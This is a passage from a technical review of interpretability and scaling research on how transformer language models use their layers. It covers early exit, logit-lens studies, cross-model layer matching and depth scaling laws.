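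Kaplan's data allow a cleaner comparison, because Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B both have 28 layers. With a trained translation at layer 14, predictions were acceptable 63.1% of the time in the smaller model and 59.6% in the larger one. The smaller model was also ahead at layers 9 and 18. Making the layers bigger without adding any did not make the answer settle earlier here. However, a larger model's predictions may be more confident, which would leave fewer acceptable tokens and make the test harder.

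Averages also hide differences between tokens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared common and rare tokens in five sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models. Rare tokens settled later in all five, and tuned lenses confirmed the delay. The gap was 0.4 layers in the 70-million-parameter model, which has 6 layers, and 7 layers in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which has 24. As a share of depth, it grew from about 7% to 29%. The average for these models therefore depends on which words a text contains.

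Even if the answer settles at a smaller fraction of the depth in larger models, it may still take more layers. For example, an answer that settles 70% of the way through a 32-layer model takes about 22 layers, while one that settles 60% of the way through an 80-layer model takes 48.

### Experts and training

Adding experts to a model may delay the point at which its answer settles. Wei and colleagues compared the dense Qwen3 8B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 of its 30 billion parameters for each token. They also included a 7B state space model, which carries a running memory through the text instead of using attention. The dense model's logits approached their final values gradually, and the mixture-of-experts model's did so later. The state space model was the least suitable for early exit. But gpt-oss-20b, which scored as the most suitable, is also a mixture-of-experts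 model. With only one model of each type, the comparison also can't separate the effects of design from those of training.

Lee, Biloki and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models*. They trained small 16-layer models with and without experts, using the same data and the same number of active parameters per token. They then let tokens exit early when the entropy of the prediction fell below a threshold. When this saved 10% of the computation, perplexity was 55.4 for the dense model and 75.7 for the one with experts. The model with experts had predicted better than the dense one at full depth, so exiting early worsened its predictions more. This agrees with Wei and colleagues, but the models tested were far smaller than the ones people use.

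Lee and colleagues also trained models that run the same eight layers twice. In the mixture-of-experts version, about 65% of tokens were close to their final prediction after the first pass, compared with about 30% at the same depth in the ordinary mixture-of-experts model. The answer seems to arrive earlier, probably because of the architecture. The first pass ends with the layer that normally feeds the output matrix, so its result is already in a readable form.

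The depth at which the answer is settled can also change during training. In saved checkpoints of Pythia-12B, Wei and colleagues found that early in training, each layer's similarity to the final layer rose almost linearly with depth. By the end of training, similarity stayed low through the middle layers and rose steeply near the top. They interpret this as the middle layers taking on specialised work. If so, the early checkpoints looked more suitable for early exit partly because their middle layers did less.

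Post-training had a similar effect in Qwen3 4B, where the instruction-tuned version's logits approached their final values later than the base model's. These are single cases, and training can also have the opposite effect. A version of Llama 3 8B trained with LayerSkip scored 0.54 on EAS, up from 0.46.

### Which tokens settle first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to follow predictions through the layers of GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They describe the process as guessing and then refining. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, but only about a third of the model's final predictions come from that group. Later layers changed about 80% of the early predictions from this group, and nearly all of the early predictions that were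 rare words.

Gupta and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that early layers have gathered little context, and without context the best guess is a common word. The lens itself could produce the same pattern, because its training rewards falling back on common words when an early vector contains little information. The plain logit lens does not show the pattern, but it decodes early layers poorly. To test for this bias, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with the influence of the word "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent early prediction. This makes a simple training bias a less likely explanation, but does not show that the model itself uses these words as guesses.

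Words such as "the" and "of", along with punctuation, reached the top of the ranking much sooner than nouns, verbs and adjectives. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first ranked top at around layer 5 on average, and content words closer to layer 20. First appearance can make a token seem settled too early, because a lens that keeps ranking "the" first will be right early whenever the answer is "the". Gupta and colleagues therefore also recorded when each token reached a given rank for good, and found the same order.

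When the models recalled facts, the first token of a multi-token answer took the most depth. Gupta and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", where the answer is "New York City", and kept only the correct answers. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer became the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. One-token answers became the top prediction at about layer 15. It makes sense that later tokens are easier, since "New York" already makes "City" likely. It is harder to explain why the first token takes more depth than a one-token answer. The researchers suggest that the model has to prepare for the rest of the answer when it predicts the first token. But when the models recalled a wrong fact, longer answers did not take more depth than one-token answers.

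Multiple-choice questions showed two phases. In the first half of the stack, the valid labels, such as A, B, C and D, rose to the top ranks. In the second half, the ranking among them kept changing until one came out ahead. To test this without the lens, Gupta and colleagues used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the model on a sentiment question, whose valid answers are "positive" and "negative".
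2. Save the residual vector at the position where the answer comes next, after a chosen layer.
3. Run the model on an MMLU question and put the saved vector in at the same layer and position.
4. See which kind of answer comes out.

After a swap in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. Later attention could still bring in information from the rest of the exam question. After a swap in a late layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative". The change from letters to these words was fairly abrupt, and in three of the four models it came where the lens predicted. In Llama 3 8B it did not, partly because near misses such as "neutral" and lower-case letters took top ranks.

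The test is good causal evidence that the set of possible answers becomes fixed partway through the network. It is weaker evidence that later layers reason about which answer is correct, because a swap between tasks doesn't show when the model picks between A and B. Gromov and colleagues' pruning results suggest that this choice may need few of the later layers, since Llama 2 models kept their MMLU scores until they had lost about half their layers.

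All four models date from 2019 to 2024 and have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results cannot show whether the same order holds in much larger models or in models trained to write out long chains of thought. Gupta and colleagues leave reasoning models to future work.

### Why the remaining layers still matter

A model's output is a probability distribution, which keeps changing after the top token has settled. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, call a token saturated once its rank no longer changes in later layers. In GPT-2 XL, tokens tended to saturate in order of rank, starting with the top token. In one example, "toy" settled into first place at layer 44, "ball" into second at layer 45 and "ribbon" into third at layer 46. Chatbots usually sample from several likely tokens, so the lower-ranked ones also affect what they write. The same ordering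 appeared in a GPT-2 XL with random weights, so some of it comes from the architecture.

Small errors can also ruin a long answer. Kaplan trained translations at half depth for Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and let a token exit when the early prediction was confident enough. How often tokens could exit early depended heavily on the text. When he required 90% of the early tokens to be acceptable, the 1.5B model could exit early on 96% of tokens in arithmetic word problems but only 8% in explanations written in Chinese. Wei and colleagues found that the task made little difference in Qwen3 8B, but they averaged similarity over tokens instead of counting exits. By Kaplan's measure, arithmetic looked like the safest use of early exit.

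He then checked the answers. At full depth, all three models solved 60 out of 60 problems. With a confidence threshold of 0.7, which let between 55% and 78% of tokens exit early, they solved 10, 12 and 28. A typical reply was about 200 tokens long, and perhaps five of those carried the answer, so the mistakes barely affected an average over all tokens. Raising the threshold to 0.85 brought the 7B model up to 34 correct answers, but the 1.5B model only to 11. The two have the same number of layers, but the 7B model is wider, and here it lost fewer correct answers to early exit even though fewer of its half-depth predictions were acceptable overall.

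Mistakes also build up as the model writes. When Kaplan made every token exit at layer 12 of a 24-layer model, perplexity rose from 1.70 to 178, and the text typically stayed coherent for only about eight tokens.

Later tokens also depend on the skipped layers through attention, which in each layer reads keys and values, the vectors that layer stored for earlier tokens. If "Paris" exits after layer 20, layers 21 to 32 have nothing stored for it when the next token arrives. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipping a single late layer of Llama 3.1 70B hardly affected later tokens, but early exit skips all the remaining layers, and does so for many tokens. Shen and Zou (2026) compared the usual workarounds in *River-LLM*. A system can compute the missing entries later, which loses much of the saving, or hide the token from the layers it skipped, which harms accuracy. It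 can require each token to exit no later than the one before, which limits the opportunities to exit early. Or it can copy the exit layer's vector to the skipped layers and compute approximate keys and values from it.

Copying worked well in the 8-layer T5 that Schuster and colleagues tested, but it seems to work less well in larger models. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) reports that copying lowered T5-small's score on a dialogue summarization test by 0.67 points and T5-large's by 1.24. The experiment again used perfect exits, so every early token matched the full model's choice. The vectors at the exit layer and the final layer became less similar as the decoder grew. In these older models, the internal state therefore changed more after the next word was settled when the model was larger.

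In Shen and Zou's own method, a token that "exits" still passes through copies of the remaining layers whose weights use only 4 bits each. These copies compute the keys and values that would otherwise be missing. This made generation 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast on maths and coding tasks.

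## Do extra layers do new work or the same work in smaller steps?

Pruning and early exit show what a model loses when it runs fewer layers, but not what the omitted layers were doing or whether a deeper model does anything that a shallower one cannot. A 48-layer model might go through the same 28 steps as a 28-layer model from the same family, then use its other 20 layers to build on the result. Or it might spread the same work over all 48 layers, with each doing a little less.

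Suppose a small model has 28 layers and a large one has 48. If the extra layers do new work, layer 14 of the small model should resemble layer 14 of the large one, and the large model's last 20 layers should resemble nothing in the small one. If the large model spreads the same work over more layers, layer 14 of the small model should resemble layer 24 of the large one, because both are halfway through. Most comparisons so far look more like the second case, but the work is spread unevenly, and the methods could miss small amounts of new work.

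### A change halfway up Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues looked mainly at Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ran most of their tests on just ten GSM8K problems. They began by measuring how much each layer adds, compared with what the residual stream already holds:

relative contribution of layer i = ‖aᵢ + mᵢ‖ / ‖hᵢ₋₁‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. If the stream has length 50 and a layer adds a vector of length 10, the layer's relative contribution is 0.2. In Llama, the contribution held fairly steady through the first half of the stack, dropped sharply near the middle, most steeply for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. The stream gets longer as layers add to it, so a gradual decline would be unsurprising, but this drop was fairly sudden.

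The cosine similarity between each layer's addition and the stream changed at the same place. It was near zero in the first layer, which probably gathers context from neighbouring tokens. It was then positive for a while, mostly negative for the rest of the first half, and positive again from around the middle. Csordás and colleagues roughly interpret this last change of sign as the model going from erasing features to strengthening the ones it already has.

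Neither measure involves changing the model, so they also skipped layers one at a time. Skipping a layer in the first half changed much of what later layers added, but skipping one in the second half changed little, even though the second-half layers mattered about as much for next-token prediction. The late layers therefore seem to do useful work without relying much on each other.

To see whether later tokens rely on that work, Csordás and colleagues chose a position in the text, skipped a layer for every token up to and including that position, and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Suppose a solution reads "12 boxes of 3 make 36, and half of that is", and layer 60 does something at "36" that the model needs to write "18". Skipping layer 60 through "36" should then disturb what follows. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model hardly affected later tokens, except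 for a few layers at the very top. The logit lens results were consistent with this, since the early prediction began to approach the final one at about the depth where the other measures changed. The upper half of this model appears to work mostly on predicting the next token and to compute little that later tokens use.

Layers sometimes build directly on each other. Csordás and colleagues removed what one layer had added from the input of a single later layer. This had little effect for most pairs of layers but a strong effect for a few, including some that were far apart. The strongly affected pairs may be parts of circuits.

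Llama 3.1 8B and 405B behaved much like the 70B model. The effect was weaker in Qwen3 8B and 14B but still present. The NeurIPS 2025 version of Csordás and colleagues' study adds OLMo 2, an open research family. In Qwen3 32B, by contrast, all layers make sizeable contributions, and the early ones contribute less than the late ones. Its layers also make little use of lower layers' outputs for previous tokens until around layer 40, where a single layer brings most of the earlier information together. Late layers still had little effect on later tokens, but the change in how layers are used does not always come halfway through the network.

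Ten school maths problems are a small sample, and may not include one that needs a rarely used layer.

### Counting the layers after the change

Hu and colleagues turned these patterns into numbers so that they could compare the sizes of Qwen2.5 from 1.5B to 32B. They use three definitions of effective depth, the layer at which a model stops building features and starts refining its prediction:

- **Cosine:** the layer where the similarity between additions and the stream goes from negative to positive. They average the similarity over whole layers, attention parts and MLPs.
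- **KL divergence:** the layer where the gap between the logit-lens prediction and the final one falls below half of its largest value.
- **Overlap:** the layer where the share of top-five tokens that the lens and the final prediction have in common first exceeds 0.3.

They number layers from 0, so an effective depth of 30 covers 31 layers, and the effective depth ratio is

ratio = (effective depth + 1) / number of layers

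On GSM8K, the cosine definition gives the 14B base model an effective depth of 30 out of 48 layers, and the 32B base model 46 out of 64. The ratios are 31/48 = 0.65 and 47/64 = 0.73. Hu and colleagues conclude that the ratio stays about the same across all sizes, and that larger models therefore have more "ineffective" layers, which do not help to build features.

The counts for these two models do not support the second conclusion. The 14B model has 48 − 31 = 17 layers after the transition, and the 32B model has 64 − 47 = 17, so all 16 of the larger model's extra layers come before the transition. If the ratio had stayed at 0.65, the 32B model would have had about 23 layers after it. The two base models also match each other on the other two datasets, with 20 layers each after the transition on HellaSwag and 17 each on problems from AIME, a mathematics contest for secondary school students.

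The comparison across all four sizes is cleaner with the instruction-tuned models. The table shows their ratios on GSM8K and, in brackets, the number of layers after the effective depth.

| Model | Layers | Cosine | KL divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 0.75 (7) | 0.82 (5) | 0.86 (4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.75 (7) | 0.93 (2) | 0.96 (1) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.69 (15) | 0.88 (6) | 0.96 (2) |
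| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.73 (17) | 0.92 (5) | 0.95 (3) |

The number of ineffective layers under the cosine definition roughly doubles as model depth increases from 28 to 48 layers, then barely changes. It does not grow at all under the other two definitions. The ratio is fairly stable under all three, so that half of the claim is better supported. However, the number of ineffective layers depends on the definition. The 32B model has 17 under one definition and 3 under another.

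Calling these layers "ineffective" is also misleading. In Llama 3.1 70B, the layers after the transition affected the current prediction considerably, and the cosine measure is no evidence that such layers could be removed from Qwen without harming it.

The 1.5B and 7B models again show the effect of widening layers without adding more. The cosine transition comes at the same layer in both, but the 7B model reaches the KL threshold three layers later. This agrees with Kaplan's finding that the 7B model's answer does not settle any earlier than the 1.5B model's.

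Some individual numbers are unreliable. For a 1.5B model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1, the KL definition gives an effective depth of 1 on GSM8K, but 20 on HellaSwag and 24 on AIME. The cosine definition gives the maths-specialised 7B model an effective depth of 11 on GSM8K and 16 on both HellaSwag and AIME. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures can be unstable, so a difference of a few layers between two models may mean little.

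### Matching the layers of two models

A stable ratio shows only that the turning point sits at about the same relative depth. It leaves open whether the layers on either side do the same things in both models. Csordás and colleagues tested this more directly with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48. For each pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map: a matrix W that turns the small model's vector for a token into a prediction of the large model's vector for the same token. With 28 × 48 = 1,344 pairs, this took 80 days of GPU time. They scored each map by its relative error:

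error = ‖h_large − W·h_small‖ / ‖h_large‖

Computation that exists only in the deeper model should be hard to predict from any layer of the shallower one. The lowest prediction errors formed a diagonal from the bottom of both models to the top. For example, layer 7 of the small model, a quarter of the way up, best predicted layers near layer 12 of the 14B model, also a quarter of the way up. If the 14B model had done the small model's work first and then gone further, layers with the same number would have matched best, and the good matches would have ended at around layer 28. Csordás and colleagues describe the larger model as a stretched-out version of the smaller one.

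This was a single pair of models, and the larger model also has bigger layers, with 40 attention heads in each against 12. A much broader comparison comes from Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. They compared 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from five developers. The models' vectors have different lengths and different axes, so instead of comparing them directly, Wolfram and Schein compared which texts each layer treats as alike:

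1. Run 2,048 web texts through both models.
2. Take one layer from each model and save its vector for the last token of every text.
3. For each text, find the ten other texts whose vectors are most similar to its own, once for each layer.
4. Count how many of those ten neighbours the two layers share, and average over all the texts.

As a formula, with N texts and k neighbours,

similarity = (1 / kN) · Σₓ |A(x) ∩ B(x)|

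where A(x) and B(x) are the sets of neighbours that the two layers give for text x. Two unrelated layers would share about 0.5% of their neighbours by chance.

For a text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B agreed on seven of the ten nearest neighbours. Many of these texts end by inviting the reader to follow someone on Twitter, though they have little else obviously in common. Layer 30 of Llama gave ten different neighbours, six of which it shared with layer 40 of Gemma. So the two models, from different companies, passed through similar groupings in the same order. Matching layers can be at different relative depths, since layer 10 is 31% of the way up Llama and layer 20 is 48% of the way up Gemma.

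Every pair of models showed the diagonal, including pairs with Falcon Mamba, a state space model. But the statistical test for it is loose when the models differ a lot in depth. For Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers, and Mistral 7B, with 32, it counts 49 Llama layers as "on the diagonal" for each Mistral layer. That band includes layers with the same number and those at the same relative depth, so the test can't distinguish stretching from extra layers on top. The most similar layers stayed fairly close to equal relative depth in the pairs that Wolfram and Schein compared, which is better evidence for stretching.

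The stretch is uneven, though. In the Llama and Mistral pair, the early layers matched almost one to one. An even stretch would pair layer 12 of Mistral with layer 30 of Llama, whereas one-to-one matching would pair it with layer 12. The middle layers of Llama corresponded to far fewer layers in Mistral, and the late layers resembled each other so much that the diagonal blurred. Wolfram and Schein report that the first 15 to 20 layers generally match with little compression. They suggest that models of every size have to parse their input, while the middle layers may do more abstract and optional work that a small model fits into fewer layers. If that is right, much of the added depth goes into the middle of the stack, where "the same work" is hardest to define.

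The diagonal also depends on the input. With strings of random characters, the models still shared many neighbours, but the diagonal disappeared. Early and late layers grouped the strings by their last few characters, and the middle layers differed between models. The diagonal was also weak when one model was given English book passages and the other their German translations. The shared sequence therefore seems to come from how models process real text, rather than being something any stack of layers would produce on any input.

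### A task with a known number of steps

Nobody knows how many steps it takes to predict a word of ordinary English, so it is hard to tell when a model has more layers than it needs. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on artificial languages. Each sentence starts from one hidden symbol, which expands into two, then four, then eight, and finally into 16 visible words. The best possible way to predict the next word takes seven sequential steps, three up from the words so far to the hidden symbols and four back down to the next word.

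The main experiments used two languages with the same upper rules but different words, so that every sentence had an exact translation. In an 8-layer transformer, the vectors for a sentence and its translation were most alike in the middle layers and least alike near the bottom and top, as the seven-step method predicts. Models with seven or more layers showed the same pattern, and adding layers spread it over the whole stack.

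This is the clearest case of stretching, because Doshi and colleagues control the task and know its solution. But stretching is also all that extra layers could do here, because seven steps already give the best possible prediction. Ordinary text may contain patterns that longer and longer computations predict better, in which case a deeper model could still use its extra layers for new work. The experiment also measures similarity between translations, which is only indirect evidence of the computation.

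### Steps along a path, or many rough attempts?

"The same work in smaller steps" could describe two different processes, which *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) calls procedural assembly and ensemble averaging. In procedural assembly, each layer moves the vector a short way along a path, and the next layer continues from there. In ensemble averaging, many layers each make a rough attempt at the same correction, and their errors partly cancel when the model adds the attempts together. The paper contrasts both with compositional assembly, in which each further layer builds more abstract features out of simpler ones.

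Liu and colleagues measured how far each layer turns the residual vector in Pythia models, using about two million tokens of web text. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, and the layers between them by only about 26 degrees each. If the model were composing features, it should finish simple tokens early, and their vectors should then stop moving. Only 0.4% of tokens behaved this way, and the ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents.

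In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the vector less on average. The turn was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so it was about half as large in a model with twice as many. The first and last layers turned the vector by a similar amount at every size, so a few layers may do the same work regardless of depth. Qwen2.5 models behaved much like Pythia. The older OPT models differed somewhat, and their last few layers may all carry out a fixed operation.

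Small turns are consistent with both the smooth path and the repeated attempts. On a smooth path, consecutive steps should point in similar directions, but in Pythia the angle between one layer's addition and the next was typically large. Since nobody knows how large that angle should be on a smooth path, Liu and colleagues built a toy model, a stack of MLPs without attention, in which they could control the process. A teacher with 128 layers produces the correct outputs, and students with 6 to 48 layers learn to copy them. The teacher's vector follows a smooth path when all its layers share the same weights, but when each layer has its own random weights, the vector moves more like a random walk, which no smaller set of smooth steps can follow.

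A short calculation shows how the students' loss should fall with the number of layers, ℓ, in each case:

- **Repeated attempts:** Each layer adds an error of about 1/ℓ. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is about √ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it is proportional to 1/ℓ.
- **Steps along a smooth path:** Each step misses the path by about 1/ℓ². The total error is about √ℓ × 1/ℓ² = 1/ℓ^1.5, so the loss is proportional to 1/ℓ³.

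The experimental results were consistent with this. After enough training, the exponent was close to 3 with the smooth teacher and 1 with the random one. Taking more accurate steps, with two MLPs in each block, raised the exponent to about 4 with the smooth teacher but left it at 1 with the random one, which gives the steps no path to follow.

### The loss formula

To find the exponent for real language models, Liu and colleagues split the loss into separate terms for width and depth. Earlier formulas usually combined the two into a single term for the number of parameters. The new one is

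L = c_m / m^α_m + c_ℓ / ℓ^α_ℓ + c_D / D^α_D + L₀

where m is the width, ℓ the number of layers, D the number of training tokens and L₀ the loss that no model of this kind can avoid. The c's and α's are constants that they fit to data. The data came from Chinchilla, a project in which Google DeepMind trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text. After leaving out the 40 results with the highest loss, Liu and colleagues had about 200 left.

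The fitted depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3, close to 1 and far from 3. Excluding the first and last layers from the count, because they behave differently, gave 1.1 ± 0.2. The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08. The formula matched the losses with an average error of 0.4%. Liu and colleagues conclude that depth probably helps by averaging over similar layers.

The evidence that layers average rather than take smooth steps is weaker than the evidence against much composition. In the toy model, the exponent was also close to 1 early in training when the teacher was smooth, and it stayed low for longer when the correct outputs were sharply peaked on a few options. Language models often make peaked predictions too, and developers usually stop training while the loss is still falling, so an exponent of 1 could come from smooth steps that are not yet fully trained. Liu and colleagues argue that this effect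 should not be counted in the depth term, but their formula has no term for depth and training acting together, so the fit can't cleanly separate them. They also say that some other process could produce the same law.

Averaging is compatible with layers doing different jobs. Liu and colleagues allow for groups of layers with different jobs, where a deeper model has more layers in each group. That would explain why models go through recognisable stages and why layers at the same relative depth match between deeper and shallower models.

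### What doubling the depth should buy

In a follow-up, *Neural Scaling Universality*, two of the same researchers (Liu and Gore, 2026) set the depth and width exponents to exactly 1 and fitted the remaining constants to 235 Chinchilla results. They estimated a loss of 2.98/ℓ due to depth ℓ and 381/m due to width m, on top of an unavoidable loss of 1.785, all in nats (the usual unit for next-token loss). When they let the exponents vary, the depth exponent was 0.97 ± 0.20.

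The table applies the depth term to models of the same width, trained on the same amount of text.

| Layers | Loss due to depth (nats) | Saved by the last doubling | Resulting drop in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.186 | – | – |
| 32 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 8.9% |
| 64 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 4.5% |
| 128 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 2.3% |

Each doubling of depth adds twice as many layers as the one before and reduces the loss by half as much. A doubling removes half of the loss due to depth, but it would remove seven eighths if layers took smooth steps and the exponent were 3. The earlier fit is fairly uncertain, and with exponents of 0.9 and 1.5 a doubling would remove 46% and 65%, respectively.

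Depth also accounts for only a small part of the avoidable loss. According to Liu and Gore, when a developer divides a computing budget optimally, limited data, width and depth contribute to this loss in the proportions 3:2:1. Depth contributes a sixth, so doubling the number of layers and changing nothing else would remove only a twelfth of the avoidable loss. The best width is about 64 times the number of layers, but any ratio from 20 to 180 requires less than 5% extra compute. A developer can therefore choose a fairly shallow or deep design without losing much. This may be one reason recent models have grown by adding experts instead of layers, although the formula covers only dense models.

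The constants vary between model families. For Pythia, the loss due to depth is 7.26/ℓ, more than twice as large as for Chinchilla, although the two fits use losses on different texts. Pythia's depth and width terms are also less certain because it has few model sizes.

Extra depth may even do harm. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) reports on 30 transformers with 2 to 80 layers and up to 7 billion parameters, and concludes that beyond a critical depth, more layers make a model worse. At the 7B size, a model with 64 layers had a loss 0.12 nats higher than one with 32. The deeper model is narrower at a fixed size, which should offset some of the gain from depth, but not enough to explain this result. For two models with exactly 7 billion parameters, Liu and Gore's constants still predict a loss about 0.01 nats lower for the 64-layer model. Their simple formula probably leaves out something about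 how well training works in very deep, narrow models.

### Where new work could hide

A linear map can have a very small error and still miss something important. Suppose the large model's vector has length 100, and one layer has added a new feature of length 5. A map that predicts everything except that feature has a relative error of only 0.05, but later layers may need the feature to produce the answer. The diagonal shows which layers match best, so it would still appear if the larger model did all of the smaller model's work and a little more.

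There is some evidence that what linear maps miss is meaningful. In pretrained language models, Doshi and colleagues subtracted from each layer's vector what a linear map could predict from the layer before. The remainder was more alike across languages than the full vectors were, so a small prediction error should not count as noise. But their maps ran between neighbouring layers of a single model, so this does not show that larger models contain new computations.

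Averages could also hide long chains of dependent steps. The relative contributions, cosine similarities, angles and loss are all averaged over many tokens, most of which are easy. If only the few tokens that carry the answer to a maths problem needed such a chain, they would barely affect an average. The 0.4% of tokens that Liu and colleagues could tell apart stopped early, and a similar number that needed unusually deep computation could easily go unnoticed. Pruning gives a reason to take this seriously, because removing a single layer sometimes ruined a model's maths or coding while leaving its summaries mostly intact.

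The most direct challenge to the picture of independent layers is Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*. They measure what layers produce only when they act together. If g(h) is what a layer adds to the stream when it receives the vector h, the joint effect of layer i and a later layer j is

joint effect = gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h)

which is the difference that layer i makes to what layer j adds. In the made-up model with four layers, layer 3 adds 1 to the answer score if layer 1 has run and nothing if it has not, so the joint effect of the two is 1. Kim and Lim divide this by the size of the later layer's actual addition, which here also gives 1. For three or more layers, they subtract everything that smaller groups of those layers can explain, so that only the part that needs all of them is left.

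In all seven models tested (five sizes of Pythia, OLMo 1B and Amber 7B), the joint effect of neighbouring layers was larger at the end of training than at the earliest checkpoint, for every group size from two to six. For groups of six layers in Pythia-6.9B, it rose from 0.02 to 1.40. Deleting the joint effect also did more damage than deleting a random vector of the same length in all 35 comparisons. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting the three-layer effect multiplied perplexity by 809, while deleting the random vector multiplied it by 2. The gap was much smaller in Amber, where perplexity was multiplied by 1.8 and 1.05 respectively.

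This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of averaging, in which each layer works independently. It does not rule out stretching, because the steps of a stretched computation also depend on each other. It also does not clearly contradict what Csordás and colleagues found in Llama, where the early layers built on each other and the late ones did not, because the joint effects in Pythia-410M were concentrated in the early part of the stack. Removing layers 5 to 7, which interacted most strongly, raised perplexity from 35 to 2,130, while removing layers 10 to 12, which interacted most weakly, raised it to 84.

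In Kim and Lim's measurements of Pythia, the joint effect of two neighbouring layers was 0.69 in the 16-layer model, about 0.6 in the two 24-layer models, and about 0.55 in the two 32-layer models. Neighbouring layers in deeper models thus influence each other slightly less, as expected if each layer takes a smaller step. But the untrained models show the same decline, so some of it comes from the architecture. Groups of six layers showed no clear trend. The method also leaves out layers that are far apart, where a new kind of computation might be found.

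Kim and Lim also give reason for caution about similarity measures in general, because two layers can hold very similar vectors and still do different things. Layers with similar vectors tended to have weaker joint effects in all seven models, but the link was loose, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.66. In Amber, removing the most similar pair of neighbouring layers raised perplexity from 11 to 56, while removing the least similar pair raised it only to 27.

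Deeper models get better benchmark scores, even after Csordás and colleagues accounted for width and model family. Extra layers could raise scores just by making predictions more precise, because a long answer contains many tokens and a small improvement on each can decide whether the whole answer is right. But the layers could also be doing something new that the internal measurements miss. Comparing scores can't distinguish these explanations, and the comparison did not account for training data, which may well be more plentiful or of higher quality for deeper models. Neither Csordás and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues found that harder problems shift computation into deeper layers, which is weak evidence against the extra layers doing new work. A cleaner test would be to train models that differ only in depth on the same data, and look for tasks that the shallower ones cannot learn however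 long they train.

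## Why do later layers contribute less, and can training change it?

In many models, later layers mostly refine the current prediction, and few other layers use their output. Part of the reason may be that, in a pre-norm model, each layer adds to a vector that earlier layers have already lengthened, so an addition of the same size changes it less. Experiments show that the placement of the normalisation step can determine which layers contribute little, and that two models with the same architecture can use their depth differently if they were trained differently.

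### Equal additions to a growing vector

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose that every layer adds a vector of length 1, and that these vectors point in independent random directions. With thousands of dimensions, such vectors are almost perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up as in Pythagoras' theorem. Ignoring the embedding, the stream after n layers has

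‖hₙ‖² = 1 + 1 + … + 1 = n, so ‖hₙ‖ = √n

After 4 layers the stream has length 2, so the next addition is half as long as the stream and turns it by about 27 degrees. After 64 layers the stream has length 8, so the next addition is an eighth as long and turns it by about 7 degrees.

Each addition also has less effect on the next layer's input, because Norm divides the stream by its length. Removing layer 4's addition would take away a component half as long as layer 5's input, while removing layer 64's would take away one only an eighth as long as layer 65's input. This fits the finding of Csordás and colleagues that late layers in Llama depend little on each other.

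Layer 4 has more influence than layer 64 only because more layers use its output. The final vector is a plain sum in which both layers' additions have the same length, and the last rescaling shrinks them equally. The argument therefore does not show that late layers matter less to the answer. In Llama 3.1 70B, too, late layers mattered about as much as early ones for predicting the next token.

The square-root rule assumes that layers add independent vectors of equal length, which real layers do not. If all the additions had length 1 and pointed the same way, the stream would have length 64 after 64 layers, and the next addition would be a sixty-fourth as long as the stream. If later layers cancelled part of what earlier layers added, the stream would grow more slowly than √n. The rule also predicts a smooth decline, not the sudden drop halfway through the layers of Llama 3.1 70B.

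Layers can also learn to write longer vectors as the stream grows. But if every layer added a perpendicular vector half as long as the stream, the stream would be about 1,260 times its original length after 64 layers. Weight decay, a standard training technique that pulls weights towards zero, works against such growth. Models may still write longer vectors by increasing the gains, the learned numbers by which Norm multiplies each entry after rescaling. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) examined 16 open models and found that the gains in front of the MLP grow with depth in most of them, though not clearly in Qwen2.5 or Gemma 7B.

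### Moving the normalisation step

The original transformer normalised the stream after each addition, a design known as post-norm:

hᵢ = Norm(hᵢ₋₁ + F(hᵢ₋₁))

where F is attention or an MLP. The stream now has the same length at every layer, but each rescaling shrinks everything written before. If a layer adds a perpendicular vector as long as the stream, the sum is √2 times as long, and Norm shrinks the older content to 71% of its size. After ten such steps, only 3% is left. Gradients, the signals that tell each weight how to change during training, also shrink on their way back to the early layers. In a post-norm model, the early layers should therefore be the weak ones.

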